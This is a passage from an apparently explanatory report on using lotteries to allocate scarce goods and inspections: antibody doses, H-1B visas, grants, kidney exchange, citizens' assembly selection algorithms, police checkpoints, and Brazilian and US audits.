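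The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At the White winners' rate, about 12 of the 41 would have received the drug. Staff reached fewer of the Black winners by phone, more had become ineligible, and more of those reached declined. This happened even though the hospital had opened 22 injection sites, arranged transport and written its phone scripts in plain language. McCreary and colleagues suggest that some winners were wary of an unfamiliar drug offered by a stranger instead of their own doctor. Many also worried about the cost of the injection, since only the drug was free.

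The hospital repeated the draw about every two weeks as new doses arrived, and everyone in the group eventually got an offer. Losing a draw therefore meant waiting, which is less serious than losing a draw for a single kidney.

Minnesota used a score to handle the same kind of shortage that month. According to *Using a web platform for equitable distribution of COVID-19 monoclonal antibodies*, the state's booking platform prioritized patients at higher clinical risk when supplies ran low, using a modified Mayo Clinic score. The two programmes served different patients, so their records can't show whether the score or the draw prevented more illness.

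### The American H-1B visa draw

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign workers temporarily for jobs that require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American university. Some employers, including universities, are exempt from the limit. When demand exceeds the limit, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a draw. Since 2020, employers have had to register each worker online first, and they may file a full application only if USCIS selects the registration.

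Until 2024, every registration was a separate entry, so a worker with several employers behind them had several chances. The agency's figures, which WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces, show how employers responded:

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people registered once | For people registered more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 241,299 | 28,125 |
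| 2022 | 301,447 | 211,304 | 90,143 |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 |

For fiscal year 2024, USCIS selected about a quarter of eligible registrations, so a worker with three registrations had about a 57% chance of selection, compared with roughly 25% for a worker with one. More than half of registrations that year were for people with more than one. In February 2024 the government changed the rule so that each person counted once, however many employers registered them. In the next draw, registrations for people with more than one fell by 88%.

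Some of those workers surely had several genuine job offers, so the figures don't measure fraud, but they do show how strongly the number of entries depends on the entry rule. Even a perfectly random draw could have favoured people who knew how to collect registrations. An employer that held a lottery among job applications would have the same problem if it let one person submit several.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) then replaced equal chances with a weighted lottery, effective 27 February 2026. A government survey divides the wages for each occupation and area into four levels, and the worker gets one entry if the offered wage is at the lowest level and four if it is at the highest. Because the levels are specific to each occupation and area, a well-paid worker in a modestly paid occupation can have four entries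 while a junior engineer on a higher salary has one. The department wanted to favour higher-skilled and higher-paid workers while keeping some chance for everyone else.

A worker with four entries has less than four times the chance of a worker with one, because each person can win only once. Suppose a quarter of the workers are at each wage level and there are places for half of them. If USCIS draws entries until it has enough different people, the chances from the lowest level to the highest are about 26%, 45%, 59% and 70%, so the top level's chance is 2.7 times the bottom level's. The ratio would approach four only if places were very scarce.

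USCIS held the first weighted draw in March 2026. SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, reported in July that the agency had received 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before. Workers with American advanced degrees made up 71.5% of those selected, up from 57%, and 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level.

The weights may not explain all of this. The agency had not yet published complete data on registrations and selection rates, and employers may have decided not to register low-paid workers. A second policy changed at about the same time. Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) reports that a $100,000 fee now applies to workers who are hired from abroad or need a visa from a consulate. Graduates already living in the United States can often avoid that fee, so the fee could have raised the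 share of workers with American degrees even in an equal lottery.

The wage-weighted rule remains in force. USCIS filled the year's quota by July without a second draw, and the next draw is due in March 2027. The employers taking part may change again by then, because in August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every application that counts towards the quota, including those for workers already in the country.

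Weights also create something new to manipulate. An employer could promise a wage it does not intend to pay, or choose an occupation code or job location that puts the same salary in a higher wage level. The Department of Homeland Security discusses all three in its response to public comments. An AI score that sets the odds in a lottery would give people a similar reason to manipulate the score. In an equal lottery, they have a reason to manipulate only their eligibility and the number of their entries.

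### Places at Dutch medical schools

Medical schools in the Netherlands used a national weighted lottery from the 1970s until 2017. Applicants with better marks in their final school exams had a higher chance of a place, but good marks did not guarantee one. Public anger grew in the 1990s over a student with outstanding marks who had repeatedly lost the draw. The government then let applicants with an average of at least 8 out of 10 skip the lottery, and allowed universities to choose some students themselves. The lottery ended when the universities took over selection entirely, but a later law allowed degree programmes to use draws again.

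The government's first reform moved the weighted lottery closer to a partial lottery, because the strongest applicants no longer took part in the draw. Hooker objected to weighted lotteries because the most deserving candidate can lose, and this is what upset the Dutch public. A partial lottery avoids that outcome, but it still needs a boundary that people will accept.

### Research grants

Research funders have adopted partial lotteries more widely than any other group in this section. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using them in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. Goldberg and colleagues list the British Academy, the European Research Council, Science Foundation Ireland and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation among those that followed, and their later paper adds the Austrian Science Fund and the Swedish funder Formas.

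Most of these funders set a minimum standard and hold an equal lottery among all the proposals that meet it. If 30 proposals meet the standard and there is money for ten, the best of them has the same one-in-three chance as the weakest. Goldberg and colleagues criticise equal lotteries for this, and the Swiss rule avoids the problem by funding clear winners without a draw.

The Swiss funder's scheme is also the closest to an algorithmic decision. Human panel members score the proposals, and a statistical model estimates each proposal's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, allowing for differences between reviewers. The model's output determines which proposals enter the draw. In the other schemes, people set the standard and judge which proposals meet it.

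Funders most often justify lotteries by saying they save time. Goldberg and colleagues quote the UK Metascience Unit, a government body that studies how research works, as expecting panels to spend less time on applications near the funding line because members can "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to chance. This is plausible, but a funder would have to compare panel hours with and without a lottery to know how much time it saves. The saving is also limited because reviewers still read and score every proposal before the draw.

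Theoretical work that Goldberg and colleagues cite suggests that a lottery could also reduce the effort applicants waste on proposals. Once a proposal is good enough to enter an equal draw, further polishing doesn't improve its chances. But more people may apply, because a researcher who would never have ranked in the top ten now has a one-in-three chance with a merely sound proposal. That could increase both wasted effort and the reviewers' workload.

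Supporters also hope that lotteries will help unconventional projects and researchers without a famous name. Whether they do depends on how the panel chose at the step that the draw replaces. Suppose early-career researchers wrote 30% of the proposals in a draw with equal odds. They will win 30% of the drawn grants on average, so the lottery helps them if the panel used to give them only 20% when choosing among the same proposals. But a draw can't help applicants whose proposals reviewers have already judged to be below the standard for entry.

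Funders can check this more easily than most organisations because they have scores for every applicant. They can compare the lottery's winners with the people who would have won on score alone, and follow the winners and losers of the draw for several years. The two groups differ only by luck, so a later difference in their work would show the effect of the grant. Comparing funded and rejected researchers in an ordinary competition can't show this, because the funded ones had better scores to begin with.

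Draws also suit smaller prizes. In 2025, the computer-security conference USENIX Security randomly chose which accepted papers would get a long presentation slot. Reviewers had already judged all the papers good enough, so the draw could do little damage to quality.

### Kidney exchange

None of the lotteries above was tested against an AI ranking of the same applicants. McCreary and colleagues compared their weighted draw with simulated equal ones, and the visa figures compare different years with different applicants. Kidney exchange allows a closer comparison, because researchers can run both the usual software and a lottery on the same patients. However, that software searches for the set of transplants that helps the most people, rather than predicting who deserves one.

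Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Two such patient-donor pairs can swap donors, and three can exchange in a ring. A donor with no particular recipient can start a longer chain. Exchange programmes use optimization software to find the best combination of exchanges, but many combinations are often equally good. If pair A can swap with either B or C, both options produce two transplants. The software returns only one, and which one may depend on an irrelevant detail such as the order in which it processes the data.

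Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, replace this accident with a designed lottery over the best combinations. Their method raises the lowest chance of any pair as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. They tested it on 25 pools, each with 200 pairs and ten unattached donors, taken from the records of an American exchange programme. The lottery gave pairs that the software almost always left out roughly a one-in-five chance, without reducing the number of transplants. Calculating the lottery for one pool took about ten seconds on a laptop.

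The researchers also shuffled the variables and constraints in the optimization problem before each run, so that no pair could lose repeatedly because of its position in the file. This simpler method did nearly as well as the designed lottery, which still moved 2.7% of the total chances from luckier pairs to less lucky ones.

They then simulated pools that change over time, with new pairs arriving every 30 days. When the programme allowed only two-way swaps, all three methods matched about 1,243 participants. The average wait fell from about 111 days with the ordinary software to 106 with the lottery, and the wait that one in ten participants exceeded fell from 333 days to 313. The gain is modest, and it almost disappeared in synthetic pools with many more compatible pairs. But this is one of the strongest practical cases for a draw, because the lottery does not reduce the number of transplants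 and no medical reason distinguishes the tied combinations.

The choice is harder when fairness reduces the number of transplants. Suppose pair 2 can either swap with pair 1 or join pairs 3 and 4 in a three-way exchange. Always choosing the three-way exchange yields three transplants instead of two but leaves pair 1 with no chance. Choosing each exchange half the time gives every pair at least a 50% chance and produces 2.5 transplants on average. Maximizing the product of the four pairs' chances means choosing the three-way exchange two-thirds of the time, which produces about 2.67.

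Chang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is limited. A programme with two-way and three-way exchanges can include any pair that could take part in some exchange by giving up at most three transplants. In about half of their test pools, giving up one transplant was enough to give every such pair a chance. The results come from simulations, so they don't show how patients or surgeons would react to a programme that knowingly gave up a transplant to make the chances fairer.

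### How people judge a draw

According to Goldberg and colleagues, surveys have found that most scientists with doctorates support adding a random draw after expert review when awarding grants. *Lottery or Triage?*, an experiment on public preferences for rationing scarce treatments, describes an influential pandemic-era article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses, rather than first come, first served. Lotteries in health care have otherwise been rare, though Oregon used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

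In both settings, people accept chance once no relevant reasons remain for choosing one person over another, which is close to Stone's view of the purpose of lotteries. This acceptance is weaker support for weighted lotteries, where chance can override a known difference between people. The weights can also be contentious, as they were in the H-1B rule. Commenters objected on grounds of fairness and equal opportunity and warned of harm to recent graduates, small firms and rural areas, but the Department of Homeland Security adopted its proposal unchanged.

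Support in a survey is also a poor guide to how people behave when a real prize is involved. Employers entered the H-1B draw several times for the same worker when the rules allowed it. In Pennsylvania, 40% of the people who won an antibody dose turned it down, probably more because of doubts about the drug and its cost than any dislike of lotteries. An organisation therefore cannot predict how many people it will help from the number who approve of a draw or the number who win one.

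Staff have to accept the draw as well. UPMC kept the allocation out of doctors' offices partly because refusing an eligible patient, or choosing between two, might have distressed the doctors, and partly because it could not be sure they would prescribe only to the winners. McCreary and colleagues also credit the lottery's success to support from senior managers, state guidelines that already favoured fair allocation, and an existing committee that clinicians trusted. An organisation without these might find the same lottery much harder to run.

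Surveys would be more useful if they also included people who had lost a real draw. Someone who likes the idea of a lottery may feel differently after losing to a person with a lower score, especially if the organisation publishes the scores. Dutch medical schools turned away thousands of applicants by lot over the years, and the case of a student with nearly perfect marks helped to change the rules.

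## Citizens' panels chosen by lot

Unlike lotteries for visas, medicines and grants, which give winners something they want, sortition gives them the job of advising or deciding on behalf of everyone else. Its most common modern form is the citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen people, or sometimes more than a hundred, spend several days hearing evidence on a public question and then make recommendations. The draw has to be fair to the people who want to serve and produce a group that resembles the public. These aims conflict, so organisers use software to balance them. The software calculates chances of selection and doesn't use AI to score anyone, but any organisation that draws lots under group quotas, for instance to fill a training course with a set share of older workers, faces the same calculation.

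### Arguments for and against sortition

Supporters' first argument is equality. If everyone has the same chance of serving, nobody gets extra access to power through wealth, education or connections. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sociologist Fredrik Engelstad thought this the strongest moral argument for sortition. It also counts more than 40 organisations running citizens' assemblies in over 25 countries.

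A randomly drawn group also tends to resemble the public in ways that nobody thought to measure. For example, if 17% of people have been victims of identity theft, an equal lottery over the whole population would put about 17 victims on a panel of 100 (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, *Mini-Public Selection*, 2023).

The third argument is that a panel drawn by lot is hard to capture. In *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, Procaccia compares its members to politicians who have decided not to seek re-election and so can vote as they think right. Nobody can bribe or groom the members beforehand, because nobody knows who they will be. This protection ends when the organisers announce the names, so it is weaker for an assembly that meets for months.

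Classical Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied fifty men a year to the Council of 500, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly, and voters elected only a few officials, such as generals. In the fourth century BC, Athenians picked jurors with a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots. An attendant put the candidates' name tickets into the slots, and black and white balls then dropped one by one from a tube at the side. Everyone in a row went to the courts if its ball was white and home if it was black. The candidates, who had to be male citizens over thirty, could watch the draw.

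Critics object that people drawn at random may lack the competence to make policy. Supporters reply that members hear from experts and debate the issue before deciding, and that selecting for knowledge would bias the group. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia imagine a panel on AI regulation that admits only people with technical expertise. It would probably be younger and better educated than the public, although older people and those with less access to technology are also affected. But once members of a randomly drawn panel have studied a question, their opinions may no longer match the public's, so the panel can only show what the public might think after similar study. People who disagree with its conclusions then have to trust the way the organisers chose it.

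The objection about accountability is harder to answer, because the freedom Procaccia praises also means voters can't remove a member who does badly. How much this matters depends on the panel's power. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that some theorists want assemblies to replace legislatures, but that the vast majority of assemblies only feed into ordinary policymaking. In Ireland, assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then settled both questions in referendums. Athens made its officials account for their conduct when their terms ended.

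Self-selection is the objection that most affects the design of the draw. Governments can compel jurors to serve but don't compel assembly members, so organisers invite thousands of people at random and choose the panel from those who volunteer, typically 2% to 5%. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, questions whether quotas can make up for such an unrepresentative group. Quotas can correct the balance of age or education, but they can't make the graduates who volunteer resemble those who don't.

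### Why an equal lottery over volunteers fails

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real assembly. A panel of ten will discuss climate policy, and 20% of the public is less concerned about climate change, but only four of the 100 volunteers are. If every volunteer had an equal chance, the less concerned group would get no seats about 65% of the time. To match the public, the organisers must reserve two seats for the four less concerned volunteers, giving each a 50% chance of selection, and eight seats for the other 96, giving each about an 8% chance.

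If the quotas cover only one characteristic, the organisers can hold a separate draw in each group. Real panels have quotas on several overlapping characteristics, so the choice of one member limits the choice of the rest. Suppose a panel of two needs one man and one woman, and exactly one of them must have a degree. Seven people volunteer: three women with degrees, one woman without, two men without degrees and one man with a degree. Of the 21 pairs, only seven meet the quotas. Six of these combine a woman who has a degree with a man who doesn't, and the seventh combines the woman without a degree with the man who has one.

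Equal chances are impossible here. A woman with a degree can serve only with a man without one, and vice versa, so the three women's chances must add up to the same total as the two men's. The average chance for these men must therefore be one and a half times the average for these women.

### Choosing probabilities for whole panels

The organisers still have to decide how unequal the volunteers' chances should be. The older software that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied picked members one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of selection. Their method instead sets a probability for each valid panel, and a volunteer's chance is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them.

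In the example, the organisers could make all seven valid pairs equally likely, or they could raise the lowest chance as far as possible:

| Volunteers | Chance each if all valid pairs are equally likely | Chance each if the lowest chance is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Three women with degrees | 28.6% | 25% |
| Two men without degrees | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| One woman without a degree | 14.3% | 25% |
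| One man with a degree | 14.3% | 25% |

The last column comes from giving the seventh pair a probability of 25% and each of the other six 12.5%. No draw can do better, because every pair contains exactly one woman, so the four women's chances always add up to 100%.

A computer can't list every panel in a real case. With 1,000 volunteers and 100 seats, the number of possible groups has 140 digits, and even finding one that meets the quotas can be hard. But there is always a small collection of panels that can produce the best possible chances, and the method builds one as follows:

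1. Start with a few panels that meet every quota.
2. Find the probabilities for these panels that make the least likely volunteer's chance as high as possible.
3. Search the remaining valid panels for the one that would do most to improve the result.
4. Add it to the collection and repeat steps 2 and 3. When the search finds no panel that would help, the probabilities are the best possible, even allowing for the panels that the computer never built.
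5. Draw one panel using those probabilities.

The version that organisers use, called Leximin, then raises the next-lowest chances in turn, as the kidney-exchange lottery did.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues compared Leximin with the older software on ten real pools of volunteers from six organisations. In nine of the pools, the older software gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, which had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4%. The lowest chance was at most 0.03% under the older software and 2.6% under Leximin, which took 67 minutes to run on that pool. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance under Leximin was typically about half the equal chance. In the typical pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the older software than anyone had under Leximin.

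The older software neglected people who belonged to several over-represented groups at once. The researchers show that these people could not have made up for this by volunteering more often. In the typical pool, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest. If 2% to 5% of people accept an invitation, nobody can accept 100 times as often as average.

### Drawing the panel in public

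Even the best probabilities are of little use if the public doesn't believe the organisers followed them. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) turns the probabilities into an equal lottery over a numbered list. The organisers publish 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, with code names for the volunteers. Some panels appear more than once, in proportion to their probability. Lottery machines then draw the three digits of the winning number in front of an audience. For the seven volunteers, the seventh pair would fill 250 places on the list and each of the other pairs would fill 125. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting the panels they are on. In a 2020 draw for an assembly in Michigan, one person was on 47 of the 1,000 panels and so had a 4.7% chance.

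The method loses some fairness because every probability must be a whole number of thousandths. A list of ten panels would lose much more. In the example, four women would have to share ten places, so at least one could have no more than a 20% chance. With 1,000 panels, the loss was small in all 11 real pools that Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia tested. Their best method lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.21 percentage points, from 2.6% to about 2.4% in the largest pool. Two faster methods lowered it by up to 0.66 and 0.91 points. The better of those two rounds at random, so each volunteer's chance is exactly as intended when averaged over both the rounding and the draw.

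The audience can check that the balls are fair and that the list gives the stated chances, but they would also have to check the software to know whether those chances are the fairest possible. Quotas sometimes require a volunteer with a rare combination of characteristics to be on nearly every panel, and an onlooker can't tell this apart from an organiser planting a friend. A public draw also can't show how people got onto the list of volunteers. In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal contacts, and opponents of its recommendations then questioned whether the assembly was biased. A public digital seed could replace the lottery machines, but it would not solve either problem.

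### Volunteers who misstate their characteristics

Quotas give people a reason to lie. In the climate example, a volunteer who truthfully reports being more concerned has an 8% chance of selection. Claiming to be less concerned puts the volunteer in a group of five with two seats, which raises the chance to 40%. A volunteer who is chosen this way takes a seat from the group the quota was meant to protect. People can easily guess which opinion is scarce among volunteers for a climate assembly, and nobody can verify the opinion a volunteer reports.

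Some incentive to lie is unavoidable whenever groups volunteer at different rates, but Leximin can make it much worse. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues construct a case in which half the seats must go to women and half to graduates. Nearly all the volunteers are women without degrees, a few are women with degrees or men without, and none are men with degrees. A panel can meet both quotas only if it has equal numbers of women without degrees and men with degrees, so the women without degrees have no chance of selection. If one of them claims to be a man with a degree, the others can have a small chance, but only on panels that include her. Leximin raises the lowest chances regardless of how high anyone else's become, so it always selects her.

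In tests on eight real pools, a volunteer could gain a great deal under Leximin by claiming to belong to the scarcest group in every category, even when the researchers made the pool several times larger. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues also tested rules that penalise high chances of selection. Under these rules, the gain from lying fell quickly as the pool grew, but in each of the eight pools at least one volunteer had no chance of being selected.

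*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a compromise called Goldilocks, which chooses selection probabilities to minimize the ratio of the highest to the average plus the ratio of the average to the lowest. In seven of nine real pools, both the highest and the lowest chance came within 10% of the best that any method could achieve. In four of those seven, however, the quotas forced somebody's chance to 100%, so any method would have matched the best possible highest chance. The hardest pool gives a better comparison, because the highest chance there was 3.5 times the best achievable value with Leximin and 1.4 times with Goldilocks. Goldilocks kept the lowest chance in that pool at 70% of its best possible value.

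Organisers can also reduce the temptation to lie without changing the software. If they recruited twice as many volunteers in the same proportions, the climate example would have eight less-concerned people and 192 others. Lying would then raise a volunteer's chance of selection from about 4% to 22%, a gain of 18 points instead of 32. Organisers could also drop quotas on characteristics that nobody can verify, though the panel might then miss the group the quota protected. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie usually claim to belong to a more marginalised group and act alone. That could change if assemblies gain more power.

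### Making every valid panel equally likely

Leximin fixes each person's chance of selection but not who serves with whom. In the example with seven volunteers, five pairs could give the same chances as seven, but one of the women with degrees would then never serve with one of the men without. The choice of pairs depends on details of the software. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) avoids this by making every valid panel equally likely. In principle, the organisers could draw groups at random until one meets the quotas. The quotas alone then determine the probabilities, which fits Stone's view that a lottery should shut out bad reasons, although the organisers still choose the quotas.

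Redrawing would take far too long for a real panel, so the software counts valid panels instead. It goes through the volunteers in order and includes each one with a probability equal to the share of the remaining valid panels that contain them. In the example, the first woman with a degree is in two of the seven pairs, so her chance is two in seven. If the software includes her, two pairs remain, and the first man without a degree is in one of them, so his chance is one in two. With this method and some redrawing for the quotas that are hardest to count, the software produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools within 20 minutes. The other eight all had quotas in at least eight categories.

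On 47 of these pools, de Azevedo and Gölz compared it with earlier methods. The last column is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same chance:

| Method | Lowest chance, average | Lowest chance, median | Highest chance, average | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 2.1% | 0.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 |
| All valid panels equally likely | 3.4% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 0.478 |
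| Leximin | 8.0% | 5.2% | 97.5% | 0.441 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 5.0% | 95.8% | 0.443 |

Making all valid panels equally likely is therefore less fair to individuals than Leximin, and in the typical pool somebody has less than a 1% chance of being selected. But it produces panels with more distinct combinations of characteristics, such as young rural graduates. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed the quotas for one category at a time, such as age, and checked whether the panels still met them by luck. For many categories, none of the panels in Leximin's small collection did, so the chance was zero.

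This matters because organisers may leave out a characteristic that the public cares about. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes two British surveys that tried to identify the characteristics people care about by asking them which of two invented candidates would represent them better.

Organisers can get more varied panels while keeping Leximin's chances. A second version of the software takes those chances as targets and looks for the most random draw that meets them. Its panels were almost as varied as those from the equal draw, with about 10% more distinct combinations than Leximin's. But it is slow. It produced results for 48 of the 86 pools within the time limit, and in some of those 48 the chances had not yet reached the targets.

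Neither version is as easy to use in a public lottery, because there are far too many valid panels to print, so the organisers have to publish a random sample of them and draw from that. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, there is a 99% probability that every volunteer's chance of selection is within 2.5 percentage points of the intended chance. An organiser could secretly generate many lists and publish the one that most favours a particular volunteer, but this would help that volunteer far less than secretly repeating the final draw. If the volunteer should have a 5% chance, the best of 1,000 lists would raise it to only about 5.7%.

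## Field tests of random inspections and assignments

In the inspection game, a firm's behaviour depends on its chance of being caught. Police forces and governments have tested whether real people respond the same way. Most of these tests involved no AI, but drivers, mayors and taxpayers will adapt in similar ways when a model decides where to send inspectors.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

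*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of a crackdown on drink-driving that police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran in 2010 and 2011. The chief of each police station first named and ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned stations to one of three groups. The first group held every checkpoint at the best place on the best day of the week, the second moved its checkpoints among the three places on random days, and the third had no crackdown. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. The trial covered 183 stations, of which 123 held checkpoints, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

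Across all the stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25% during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. Most of the reduction came from the rotating checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

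Rotating checkpoints did better in all versions of the results, but the size of the effect is less certain. The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% as the effect of the rotating checkpoints alone, while J-PAL gives 29% and 30%. Banerjee (2017) publicly registered the trial six years after the fieldwork, so the entry can't show which comparisons the team had planned.

At fixed checkpoints, police who checked more often caught fewer drunk drivers per night, but this didn't happen at rotating ones. Since accidents had not fallen significantly around the fixed checkpoints, drunk drivers had probably switched roads. J-PAL reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% around rotating checkpoints, perhaps because some people drank earlier in the day to avoid the police, though Banerjee and colleagues found that this rise was not statistically significant.

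Just after the crackdown, each station was meant to hold one last checkpoint at its second-best place, but only 60% did. Stations that had rotated caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, although they had never checked that road before. Drivers who met a checkpoint on one road may have suspected others elsewhere. That effect lasted only 39 days.

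Rotating checkpoints both cover more roads and are harder to predict. The trial had no group whose checkpoints rotated on a published timetable, so its results can't separate the effect of surprise from that of wider coverage. The trial also took place where there had been almost no enforcement. Surveyors who spent 925 nights at control stations saw police hold a checkpoint on seven of those nights.

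Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to compare strategies. Given what drivers in Rajasthan believed at the start, the best campaign would last about 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had correctly understood how intense the crackdown was and how long it would last, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road. Whether it is better to spread inspections out therefore depends on what people already believe.

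### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. The draw used the national lottery's machines, and the results were broadcast on television. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent one or two weeks in each municipality checking how it had used federal money. The agency published their findings and sent them to prosecutors. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

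Because the lottery picked municipalities at random, those audited for the first time can be fairly compared with those audited before. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared the two groups in audits from 2006 to 2013 and found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. An earlier audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%, but had no detectable effect on mismanagement such as badly completed paperwork.

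This comparison isolates the effect of a past audit, because both groups faced the same chance of a future one. It doesn't measure the effect of having a lottery, because every eligible mayor was subject to it. It also doesn't show that random audits work better than targeted ones.

Past audits had a lasting effect, and Avis and colleagues think this was because mayors used their own audits, and their neighbours', to guess the risk of being audited. Mayors didn't know the odds because the number of lotteries varied with the federal budget, from one in some years to seven in others. If they had known, being picked would have taught them nothing about the risk. In municipalities with local media, one more audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. The lottery machines proved that each draw was honest, but mayors still didn't know how many draws there would be.

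A separate experiment came closer to testing a pledged inspection rate. In May 2009 the CGU picked 120 municipalities at random and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This raised their annual audit risk to 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) compares the 30 with municipalities that the ordinary lottery picked at about the same time. In the high-risk group, the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing was about 10 percentage points lower, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 points lower.

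The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on two other activities. Patients still reported closed health posts and absent doctors, and the rate of wrongly paid cash benefits, already low, did not change. Zamboni and Litschig explain this by the penalties. An official who rigs a contract leaves a paper trail and can go to prison, while a health worker who misses a shift can lose a job at most and can dispute the patients' account. The benefits programme needed little enforcement because neighbours and local staff can see a family's income and number of children. On this explanation, a higher audit rate deters only where an audit can prove misconduct that carries a serious penalty.

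The main weakness is that the auditors looked only at federal money over a limited period. Mayors could have moved their corruption to other funds or waited until the audit risk fell back to 5%, and neither would show up in the data.

Brazil no longer relies only on chance to choose municipalities for inspection. The rules CGU (2015) issued let the agency use a public lottery or a "vulnerability matrix", a score built from indicators such as economic and social development. The following year, CGU (2016) still chose 70 municipalities by electronic draw.

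### Random and targeted tax audits

The U.S. Internal Revenue Service chooses most of the tax returns it audits because something about them suggests an error. Its National Research Program instead audits a random sample from each of several groups, such as the self-employed. The draw is not public, which has allowed suspicion about particular audits.

The random audits help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, puts it at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of the tax owed. Because examiners miss some errors, the IRS adjusts the audit results with a statistical technique that GAO says nearly doubles them.

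The same audits supply data for the formulas that score ordinary returns. Targeted audits are a poor source for this because they mainly cover returns the formula scored high, whereas a random sample also includes returns it scored low. This also makes random audits a good test of whether a model has become less accurate over time. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, recommended that the agency regularly measure its audit-selection models to correct such drift, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

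A random audit usually finds less unpaid tax than a targeted one, but a weighted draw can narrow the gap. Using IRS data, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested methods that give suspicious returns a higher chance of audit while still allowing an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. Each result is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return with a 20% chance counts as five returns and one with a 0.5% chance counts as 200. The researchers' method found about as much unpaid tax as methods that gave up the unbiased estimate. It works only if the recorded chances are correct and every return in the population has some chance of selection.

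Random audits also helped explain a racial disparity in targeted audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race. The result is a range because the researchers estimated race from names and neighbourhoods. They used data on 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

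Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits. Their audit rate was about 2.8 times that of other claimants, so the disparity isn't simply due to more Black taxpayers claiming the credit.

Elzayn and colleagues tested whether the disparity arose just because the software was finding the people who owed most. They used the random audits to estimate what the IRS would have found on returns it had passed over, then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants. They traced much of the disparity to a policy of looking for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. An algorithm aimed at total unpaid tax would have selected a smaller share of Black taxpayers and found more money. Its audits would also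 have cost more on average, because more of them would have involved business income, which is harder to check than whether a child qualifies as a dependant.

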